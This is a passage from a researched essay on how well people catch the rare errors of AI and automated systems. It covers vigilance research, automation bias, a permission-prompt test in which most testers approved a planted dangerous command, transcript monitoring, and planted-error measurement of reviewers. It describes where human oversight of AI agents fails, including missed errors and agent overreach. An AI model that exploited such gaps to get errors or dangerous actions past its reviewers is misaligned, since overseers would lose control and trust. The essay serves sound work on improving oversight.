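A physician who checks AI-approved prescriptions, a programmer who answers permission prompts and a safety driver in a self-driving car all have to notice the rare errors of a system that is usually right. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War. They have found that people's attention fades, and that people check less when automation behaves consistently, overlook things they seldom see, and accept wrong advice even with better evidence in front of them.

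### Attention fades over a watch

During the Second World War, radar operators on British patrol aircraft searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. In his "Clock Test", published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to press a key whenever it made a double jump.

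*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on this research, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour of the two-hour session, then declined more slowly. Later experiments found that at least half of the total loss usually came within the first 15 minutes.

In many of these experiments, people could still tell signals from non-signals as well as before, but they began to want stronger evidence before reporting a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. This isn't irrational, since it also reduces false alarms. But a supervisor who does the same will let doubtful cases pass without feeling tired or careless.

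The Clock Test resembles a safety driver's job more than a physician's. A driver has to watch continuously for something that may last a second, while a prescription stays on the screen until someone deals with it. The chapter also describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance. They still missed many signals, so a supervisor whose attention holds steady may still miss many errors.

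### People check less when automation is consistent

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed the same for some participants, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

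In one study, after about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. This is usually cited as evidence that people stop checking automation because it works well, but predictability seems to matter as well as quality, since some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor.

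Complacency also depended on having other things to do. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. Complacency therefore looks more like a decision about where to direct limited attention than like laziness. A programmer who approves an agent's commands while writing an email is in the kind of situation where Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency. A reviewer with no other work may do better, although a two-hour laboratory study can't show what happens after six months on the job.

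### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Nobody hurried them, but they gave up each search sooner after a long run of images without a target.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected a less worrying explanation, that people often saw the target but had already pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer. Without corrections, people missed 10% of tools when half the images contained one and 31% when only 2% did. With corrections, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

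Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity was a major cause of missed disease in radiology, where doctors typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in a hospital's breast-screening service (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

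The radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study, so the frequency of cancer wasn't the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues reply that doctors should be more motivated when they believe the patients are real. They couldn't have run a cleaner test, because the radiologists would have become suspicious at once if half the patients at a screening service had cancer. The study is good evidence that experts miss rare problems in their normal work, and hasty key presses are unlikely to explain most of those misses.

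Supervisors can also miss rare errors even when they catch common ones. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone who reviews refunds may therefore be good at noticing wrong amounts, which come up every week, and still miss the one payment to a fraudster.

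### People follow wrong advice

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a flight-simulation experiment in which some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. Some of them followed its advice even when that contradicted their training and instruments that were always accurate.

Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the product some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced,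 the figures were 82% and 46%.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished automation bias from complacency in a 2010 review. Complacency is a failure of monitoring that occurs when people with several tasks move their attention away from the automated one. Automation bias affects decisions, leading people either to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because the system hasn't alerted them. The two overlap, since someone who trusts a recommendation may not look for evidence against it. Parasuraman and Manzey found both in experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

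In the Utah pilot, for example, a physician who approves a renewal without reading the patient's answers is complacent. A physician who reads that the patient has had bleeding but still approves the renewal because the AI recommended it shows automation bias. Making the physician open every answer might solve the complacency but would do little about the automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial from 2025 that tested whether education about AI protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them received its normal recommendations. For the other half, the researchers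 inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with normal advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if advice on the other three worked equally well in both groups, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. That estimate still includes physicians who never looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

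Because the trial randomly assigned physicians to receive flawed advice, it gives strong evidence that the errors lowered their scores. But it doesn't show how many physicians abandoned their own correct judgment. The comparison group received good advice, which may have helped physicians who would otherwise have got a case wrong. Separating the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice would require a third group with no AI. The errors were also far more common than an organisation would tolerate in a deployed system, which could have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be at work or given them more chances to go wrong.

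### One dangerous command for 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest test of permission prompts in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

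Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews commands, blocked the command in 937 of the same 1,053 cases (89%) and did equally well in short and long sessions.

According to Anthropic's figures, the testers would have added little protection beyond the software's. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

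With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that the figure may not apply to programmers at work. The testers had no customers to protect and no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A programmer who saw a command to erase the company's database might well check it more carefully. But people often behave more carefully when they know someone is evaluating them, and programmers at work have deadlines and other distractions.

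The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than it looks because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. Testers who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random, which would have solved part of this problem. Still, earlier research on attention would lead us to expect a decline over a session.

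Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to reduce the number of prompts and says that auto mode lets Claude work for longer and increases users' output. It reported only how people and software handled dangerous commands, not how many safe ones they refused in the same experiment. A tester who refused everything would therefore have scored 100%. The testers were still probably not vigilant, since 910 of them approved a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. But 13.6% is a poor estimate of the catch rate in any particular company, and it is almost useless for estimating the catch rate of a physician who spends several minutes on each case.

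Anthropic's figures from real use suggest that the way an AI asks for approval affects whether users object. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone doesn't show they are careless, because most commands are safe. When Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety. Even so, the same users evidently don't approve everything out of habit, and they seem more willing to object to a plan they can discuss than to a shell command that follows dozens of others.

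### Whether the supervisor's own skill declines

A supervisor who relies on AI for long enough might also become worse at the underlying task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this among 19 doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. The researchers examined only colonoscopies done without AI, and compared those from before and after the doctors had regular access to AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the true drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

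A before-and-after comparison like this can show that detection fell, but not that AI caused the fall. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, or the doctors may have become busier.

A Norwegian trial designed to test for the same effect didn't find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients at the start and 27.2% at the end. The rate for inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but there was no clear change in either direction after adjusting for differences between patients.

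The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a decline. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have fallen by as much as 24%, compared with an estimated 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma in Poland. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A commentary on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also describes the evidence as reassuring. Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable concern, but the evidence for it is mixed, whereas researchers have repeatedly found failures of attention and judgment. None of these studies measured how often doctors catch an AI's mistakes.

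### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings the following year.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk. By the time it recognised the danger, it could no longer avoid the collision. The engineers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, and relied on the driver to do that.

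The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The board concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The board also blamed Uber. The company had forbidden drivers to use phones and had cameras pointing at them, but managers rarely checked the recordings. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone. The board found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing its drivers ineffectively, and failing to take adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also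 criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg was impaired and had crossed outside a crosswalk.

Mackworth's volunteers tried to concentrate and failed, whereas Uber's driver was looking at something else, which shouldn't be excused as an unavoidable limit of human attention. But the temptation to look away was foreseeable in a job that consists of watching a car drive itself along familiar roads, and Uber had designed its software assuming that drivers would resist it. One crash can't show how often safety drivers stop paying attention, but it shows that an organisation can have a supervisor, a rule and a camera in place while nobody is watching the road.

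### How a falling catch rate cancels an improvement

The share of decisions that end in an uncaught error is simple to calculate:

Errors that get through = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 decisions a month and gets 2% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. An update then halves the error rate to 1%. If the catch rate falls to 20%, the update achieves nothing:

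| | Errors | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| After it, with equally effective review | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| After it, with less effective review | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

In the last row, the share of decisions that end in an uncaught error is still 0.8%, but corrections have fallen from 120 a month to 20. A manager who judged the system by how often it was corrected would think it had become six times better, and might give it more authority.

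The reviewers may not have become less careful. Suppose half of the original 200 errors were obvious and half were subtle, and reviewers caught all of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. That gives the 60% catch rate in the first row. If the update removes only the obvious errors, the catch rate drops to 20% even though the reviewers work exactly as before. The update saves them some work but prevents only errors they would have caught anyway.

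Research on rare targets doesn't suggest that rarity alone would cause such a steep fall. In the mammogram study, the share of cancers that radiologists missed rose from 12% to 30% when the frequency of cancer fell from 50% to about 1%. Missed cancers still fell from about 60 per 1,000 cases to 3, because cancer frequency fell far more than the detection rate did. Halving the error rate would achieve nothing only if the share of errors that reviewers miss doubled. That would probably require something besides rarity, such as growing trust in the system, a heavier workload or a change in the kind of errors it makes.

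If reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors to begin with, the share they miss can't double, so halving the error rate always reduces the number that get through, even if the reviewers give up completely. Anthropic's testers, for example, let 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands through, so removing the testers would have let through only 143 more, or about 16%. A decline in the catch rate matters much more when reviewers are good. If it falls from 95% to 90%, twice as many errors reach the people the review is supposed to protect.

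## Keeping supervisors attentive and measuring whether they are

An organisation's ordinary records won't reveal a low catch rate, because a missed error looks the same in the log as a correct decision. Airports have long dealt with this by planting errors and counting how many their staff catch.

### Planted errors

Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of about 1–4% of real passengers' bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software reveals that the threat was planted, and the screener examines the bag again without it. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold.

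The method is meant both to measure screeners' performance and to improve it by giving them more threats to find. There is good evidence that it measures performance. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 728 screeners at one European airport, based on about 1.2 million planted threats, with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted threats also did better in the covert tests. But they caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted threats, so a screener who finds 90% of planted threats won't necessarily catch 90% of real ones.

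Screeners each had to be tested on about 100 planted threats for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences rather than chance. If a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average. Both threat counts rose as average scores approached 90%, because screeners' scores differed less. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when that happens.

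The evidence that planted errors make people more vigilant is weaker. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but they could tell targets from non-targets about as well as when targets were common. Planting more errors might therefore make people more willing to report errors without making them better at telling errors from correct work.

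Chen and Howe (2016) found roughly this in the laboratory, in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They tested whether one reader who also saw many planted targets could replace the usual two readers of each mammogram. Volunteers searched for simulated tumours, and the planted ones raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, the volunteers found more tumours but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial. Short bursts of frequent targets have done better. Chen and Howe describe experiments in which bursts improved the accuracy of professional baggage screeners and of specialists who check cells for cervical cancer, but the effect wears off within a few dozen cases.

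Caruso and colleagues also found that feedback after every case made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because most of it confirmed that no target was present. A company that plants errors might do better to give supervisors immediate feedback only on the planted errors.

Planted errors take up reviewers' time and can teach them bad habits. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted threat images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A screener may also assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no planted threat.

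*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes similar tests for the people who oversee AI agents. At Anthropic, monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and staff read about 50 of them. According to the paper, no AI company has published a test of how often such readers miss a problem. US clinical laboratories, by contrast, must analyse samples without being told their known results.

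### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In blind review, a reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's. This is meant to counter automation bias, since the reviewer would have to deliberately change that answer to follow bad advice. The record also shows how often reviewers change their answers and whether they were right to.

The extra time may be worthwhile for high-severity decisions, but the method is impractical for a programmer whose agent issues hundreds of commands.

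People who form their own judgments can still miss an AI's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts gave their own ratings and also judged the AI's, some of which contained planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors, including 55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest, and to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely revised their own ratings, which protects people from bad advice but can also keep them from benefiting from good advice.

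### Short shifts and rotation

European rules limit X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time, after which the screener takes a break or changes task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) write in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that the limit probably comes from research on simpler vigilance tasks, such as Mackworth's Clock Test.

Researchers tested longer screening sessions at an airport for four months. One group of 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. In the first group, detection of planted threats held steady when the workload was low or average but fell over the session when it was high, because the screeners sped up. An earlier airport study had found the same pattern. When screeners had to check more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

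Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators consider allowing screening sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. Their results are weaker evidence about compulsory hour-long sessions, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and sessions averaged only 35 minutes.

Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, found that detection fell slightly over sessions of up to 25 minutes, and fell faster under a heavy workload. But across the 642,035 screening decisions they studied, differences between individual screeners mattered much more than time or workload. An organisation may therefore gain more from finding and helping its weakest reviewers than from shortening everyone's shift.

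For people who review an AI system's work, a limit on cases per hour may matter as much as a limit on hours. Either limit requires more staff. Rotating reviewers is also harder than rotating baggage screeners, because a reviewer who takes over a complex case halfway through has to learn what has already happened.

### Driver-monitoring cameras

A driver-monitoring camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, and the car sounds a warning if the driver looks away for too long. Such a warning would have addressed the immediate problem in the Tempe crash. The drawbacks include less privacy for drivers and false alarms, which people learn to ignore.

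A camera can show whether someone is looking at something, but not whether they understand it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch while completing tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests didn't detect. The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 such errors. Neither their eye movements nor their heart and breathing data reliably showed which errors they would miss.

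The programmers' confidence in the code was no better a guide, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses. Time was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though part of that gap is the time it takes to fix an error.

Showing people where they have looked doesn't seem to help either. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports essentially no benefit across six laboratory experiments. These experiments didn't involve driving, where looking away is a common and dangerous failure, but they give little reason to use a gaze-tracking camera on a physician who is already looking at the screen.

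### Alternating manual and automated work

People can keep up their skills by doing some of the work without AI, such as every tenth case. The argument for this is that automation takes away the routine practice that prepares people to take over when it fails. One AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that their "coding skills are getting rusty".

Skill seems to help supervisors. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The colonoscopy studies don't make clear how much skill people lose when they work with AI, so manual practice is best seen as a precaution.

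Manual work is slower and, if the AI is more accurate than the person, produces more errors. Practising on old cases or in a simulator avoids the risk that those errors harm anyone. Practising only on easy live cases avoids most of that risk, but may not preserve the skills that severe cases require.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Reviewers might pay closer attention if they made fewer decisions and each one covered more. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts, which suggests they read the plans more closely.

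But rejecting plans more often than commands doesn't prove that users catch more errors in plans, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the plans or commands were bad. If 10 of 1,000 plans and 10 of 1,000 commands were dangerous, users could reject 390 plans because they dislike the approach and still approve all 10 dangerous ones. They could also reject only 30 commands and stop all 10 dangerous ones. The real difference is surely less extreme, but rejection rates alone don't measure how many dangerous plans or commands users catch.

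Plans also leave out details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. For example, a supervisor might reasonably approve a plan to delete the test accounts, but the command that carries it out could also match real customers' accounts.

One experiment suggests that deciding in advance what an AI agent may do can leave people less protected. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who set permission rules beforehand with people who approved actions one at a time. In the initial sample, those who set rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach, though with only 16 people in that group, the true gap could plausibly be from 10 to 40 points. Writing general rules differs from reviewing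 a specific plan, but both require people to foresee what the agent will do.

More detail doesn't fully solve the problem. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's work step by step missed small errors with large effects. A sensible compromise is to review the aim of the plan, then require separate approval for each irreversible action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to approving every step.

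### Automated first review

Software can check every case first and refer only the doubtful ones to a person, who then has more time for each. Claude Code's auto mode works much like this, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every referral tires the reviewer a little, so a system that refers everything can be less safe than one that refers fewer cases.

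The objection is that exceptions become rare and people lose the context they need to judge them. For example, when an agent interrupts a programmer after three hours, the programmer has to work out what the agent has been doing before deciding on the next command.

Errors can still be common among the cases the software flags, however. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and the software flags 80 of those along with 20 correct ones. The reviewer then reads 100 cases with an error rate of 80%, instead of 10,000 with an error rate of 1%. The danger is that nobody reads the other 9,900 cases, which contain 20 errors.

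An occasional alarm may not keep people alert to errors like those. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the task right after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases that AI had flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors, even if the AI found every error it could detect. When people also reviewed other cases, 27 did. The difference arose because the AI could not detect some kinds of error, a limitation that applies widely. Reviewers should therefore also see a random sample of unflagged work, including some tasks from start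 to finish so that they stay familiar with how the system normally behaves.

A sudden rise in flags can also overwhelm the staff. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that a team reading 50 transcripts a week would take years to clear 5,000 flags, although it could presumably work faster in an emergency.

### How to measure the catch rate

The company with the imaginary customer-service agent could measure its reviewers' catch rate like this:

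1. **List the types of error** in each severity tier, using past incidents. Include omissions, such as an email that leaves out a deadline. When Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, the seven that every AI reviewer missed were all omissions. People may struggle with them too.
2. **Prepare realistic cases, with and without errors.** The cases without errors are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 47 planted defects and 69 sound changes to its code. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes.
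3. **Insert them at random times**, perhaps one in every 50 cases. Staff should know that the company plants errors, but not which cases they are in.
4. **Intercept them.** The software must hold every planted case after the reviewer decides, so that no money moves and no customer receives an email. The company should test this with a harmless case first. For safety drivers, the test belongs in a simulator or on a closed track.
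5. **Count the detections** by severity, type of error, reviewer and time on shift. A reviewer who notes a doubt but approves the case has not caught the error.
6. **Tell reviewers what they missed** and retire cases that they might recognise.
7. **Report the uncertainty** along with the rate.

Suppose the company plants 40 errors and reviewers catch 34:

| Planted errors | Number | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
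|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity | 24 | 22 | 92% | 73–99% |
| High severity | 16 | 12 | 75% | 48–93% |
| First half of shift | 20 | 19 | 95% | 75–100% |
| Second half of shift | 20 | 15 | 75% | 51–91% |
| **All** | **40** | **34** | **85%** | **70–94%** |

The interval in the last row is the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the true rate were 70%, reviewers would catch 34 or more of the 40 errors only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 94%, they would catch 34 or fewer about as rarely. Reviewers could therefore miss between 6 and 30 of every 100 real errors. If they had caught 340 out of 400, the interval would narrow to about 81–88%.

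Splitting the results into groups leaves even fewer errors in each. Reviewers seem to do worse late in the shift, but a gap at least this large would occur about 18% of the time by chance alone. The calculation also treats the 40 results as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if one careless reviewer accounts for most of the misses.

The interval doesn't account for the possibility that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate real detection, partly because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. The company can compare the result with its real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether each defect was found during review, after review but before release, or after release. If reviewers catch 85% of planted errors but customers keep reporting mistakes that passed review,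 the planted errors are probably too easy to catch.

### When the rate is too low

The catch rate an organisation needs depends on how many uncaught errors it can accept. If the agent gets 1% of decisions wrong and the company can accept uncaught errors in 0.1%, reviewers must catch 90%. A measured rate of 85% is below that, but the interval includes 90%, so the true rate may be high enough. The company could reasonably plant more errors before changing anything if the tasks are low-severity, but for high-severity tasks it should assume the rate is too low until it has better evidence.

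The company can use the pattern of misses to decide what to change. If reviewers miss one type of error, they may need information the screen doesn't show, or an automated check for that type. If one person misses far more than the others, retraining or different work may help. If misses rise with workload, the company can reduce the number of cases per hour. Adding a second reviewer helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. Chen and Howe note that when one person misses a rare target, the other often does too. Until a new test shows improvement, the company can limit what the agent may do, so that each missed error does less harm.

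Evidence from working airports supports limiting workload and planting errors to measure performance. In experiments, bursts of frequent targets improved detection, but eye-movement feedback didn't. Judging first and manual practice are reasonable responses to known problems, but a company should check that they work for its own reviewers. It could introduce one of them for a random half of its reviewers and compare how many planted errors each half catches.

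## How many supervised cases justify promotion

An organisation that has measured its reviewers' catch rate can work out how much evidence a clean record provides. A few hundred cases may be enough to justify promotion for low-severity tasks, but most organisations could never collect enough cases for tasks where even one error in 10,000 is too many.

### The rule of three

If reviewers check 250 decisions and find no serious errors, the system may still make them. A system that makes a serious error in one of every 200 cases on average has a 29% chance of getting through 250 cases without one.

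To find the highest error rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, call the true rate p. If the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and taking natural logarithms gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024).

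After 250 clean cases, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors is 1.2%. It falls to 0.24% after 1,250, the number of patients in the first two phases of Utah's original contract. An organisation needs about 30,000 clean cases to show that serious errors occur no more than once in 10,000.

The 5% means that if the true rate were above 1.2%, a clean run of 250 cases would happen less than one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below 1.2% also depends on how good the system seemed beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

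A record with an error in it is still useful. One serious error in 250 cases raises the limit to 1.9%, and two raise it to 2.5%.

### Errors that reviewers miss

When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to a clean record. An error appears in the record only if the system makes it and a reviewer catches it, which happens at a rate of p × c, where c is the catch rate. Replacing p with p × c in the formula gives:

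p ≈ 3/(n × c)

The share of threats and errors that people catch varies widely. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players of a browser game caught about two-thirds of the threats, though people playing such a game probably expect some. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 28% of hidden errors in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

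| Catch rate | Limit after 250 apparently clean cases | Cases needed to show a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | 30,000 |
| 67% | 1.8% | 45,000 |
| 50% | 2.4% | 60,000 |
| 13.6% | 8.8% | 221,000 |

The last row borrows a figure from software work purely as an illustration.

Epidemiologists make the same correction for tests that miss infections. The English coronavirus survey described in *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus* planned 476 tests in each local area and assumed they would detect 65% of infections. The researchers calculated that if every test in an area came back negative, they could rule out an infection rate above 1.2%. The simple formula gives a slightly lower limit of 1.0%.

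The catch rate is itself an estimate. In the previous section's example, reviewers caught 34 of 40 planted errors (85%), but their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 94%. A cautious company would use 70% instead of 85%, which raises the limit after 250 cases from 1.4% to 1.7%.

The correction also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch every serious error. If a patient doesn't mention recent kidney damage and the records available to the physician don't show it, the catch rate for that kind of error is zero. The formula then gives no limit, however many cases the physician reviews. The only remedy is better information, such as a blood test.

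### Records that are thinner than they look

Utah's first phase originally covered 250 patients and 192 drugs, or about 1.3 patients per drug. The rule of three is inaccurate for such small numbers, but the exact formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of 95% after one clean case and 78% after two. A drug's record alone would therefore provide almost no evidence. Reaching a limit of 1.2% for each drug would take 48,000 clean renewals in total.

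The state's later amendment, which requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, helps but doesn't solve the problem. If there are nine groups of about 21 drugs each, each drug averages about 12 renewals, which gives a limit of 22%.

Judging each drug separately is too pessimistic, because the system asks similar questions about all of them. A correct renewal of one blood-pressure tablet is some evidence about the next. But combining all the drugs can hide errors on one that needs an unusual question. Suppose the system wrongly approves every renewal of a drug that accounts for one request in 500. There is a 61% chance that the first 250 renewals won't include that drug.

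A reasonable compromise is to group cases by what could go wrong. One group could contain every case involving a drug that requires a recent kidney test, whatever disease the drug treats. In work on self-driving cars, *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the reliability of machine-learning components, similarly keeps a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. An organisation can also require a minimum number of rare but dangerous cases so that common ones don't make up the whole count.

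Cases can also resemble each other so closely that they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Utah's original contract counted patients, but the amendment counts prescriptions. A patient who renews four heart drugs at once may give the same misleading answer about all four. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a standard correction for animals from the same herd, which divides the number of cases by:

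D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

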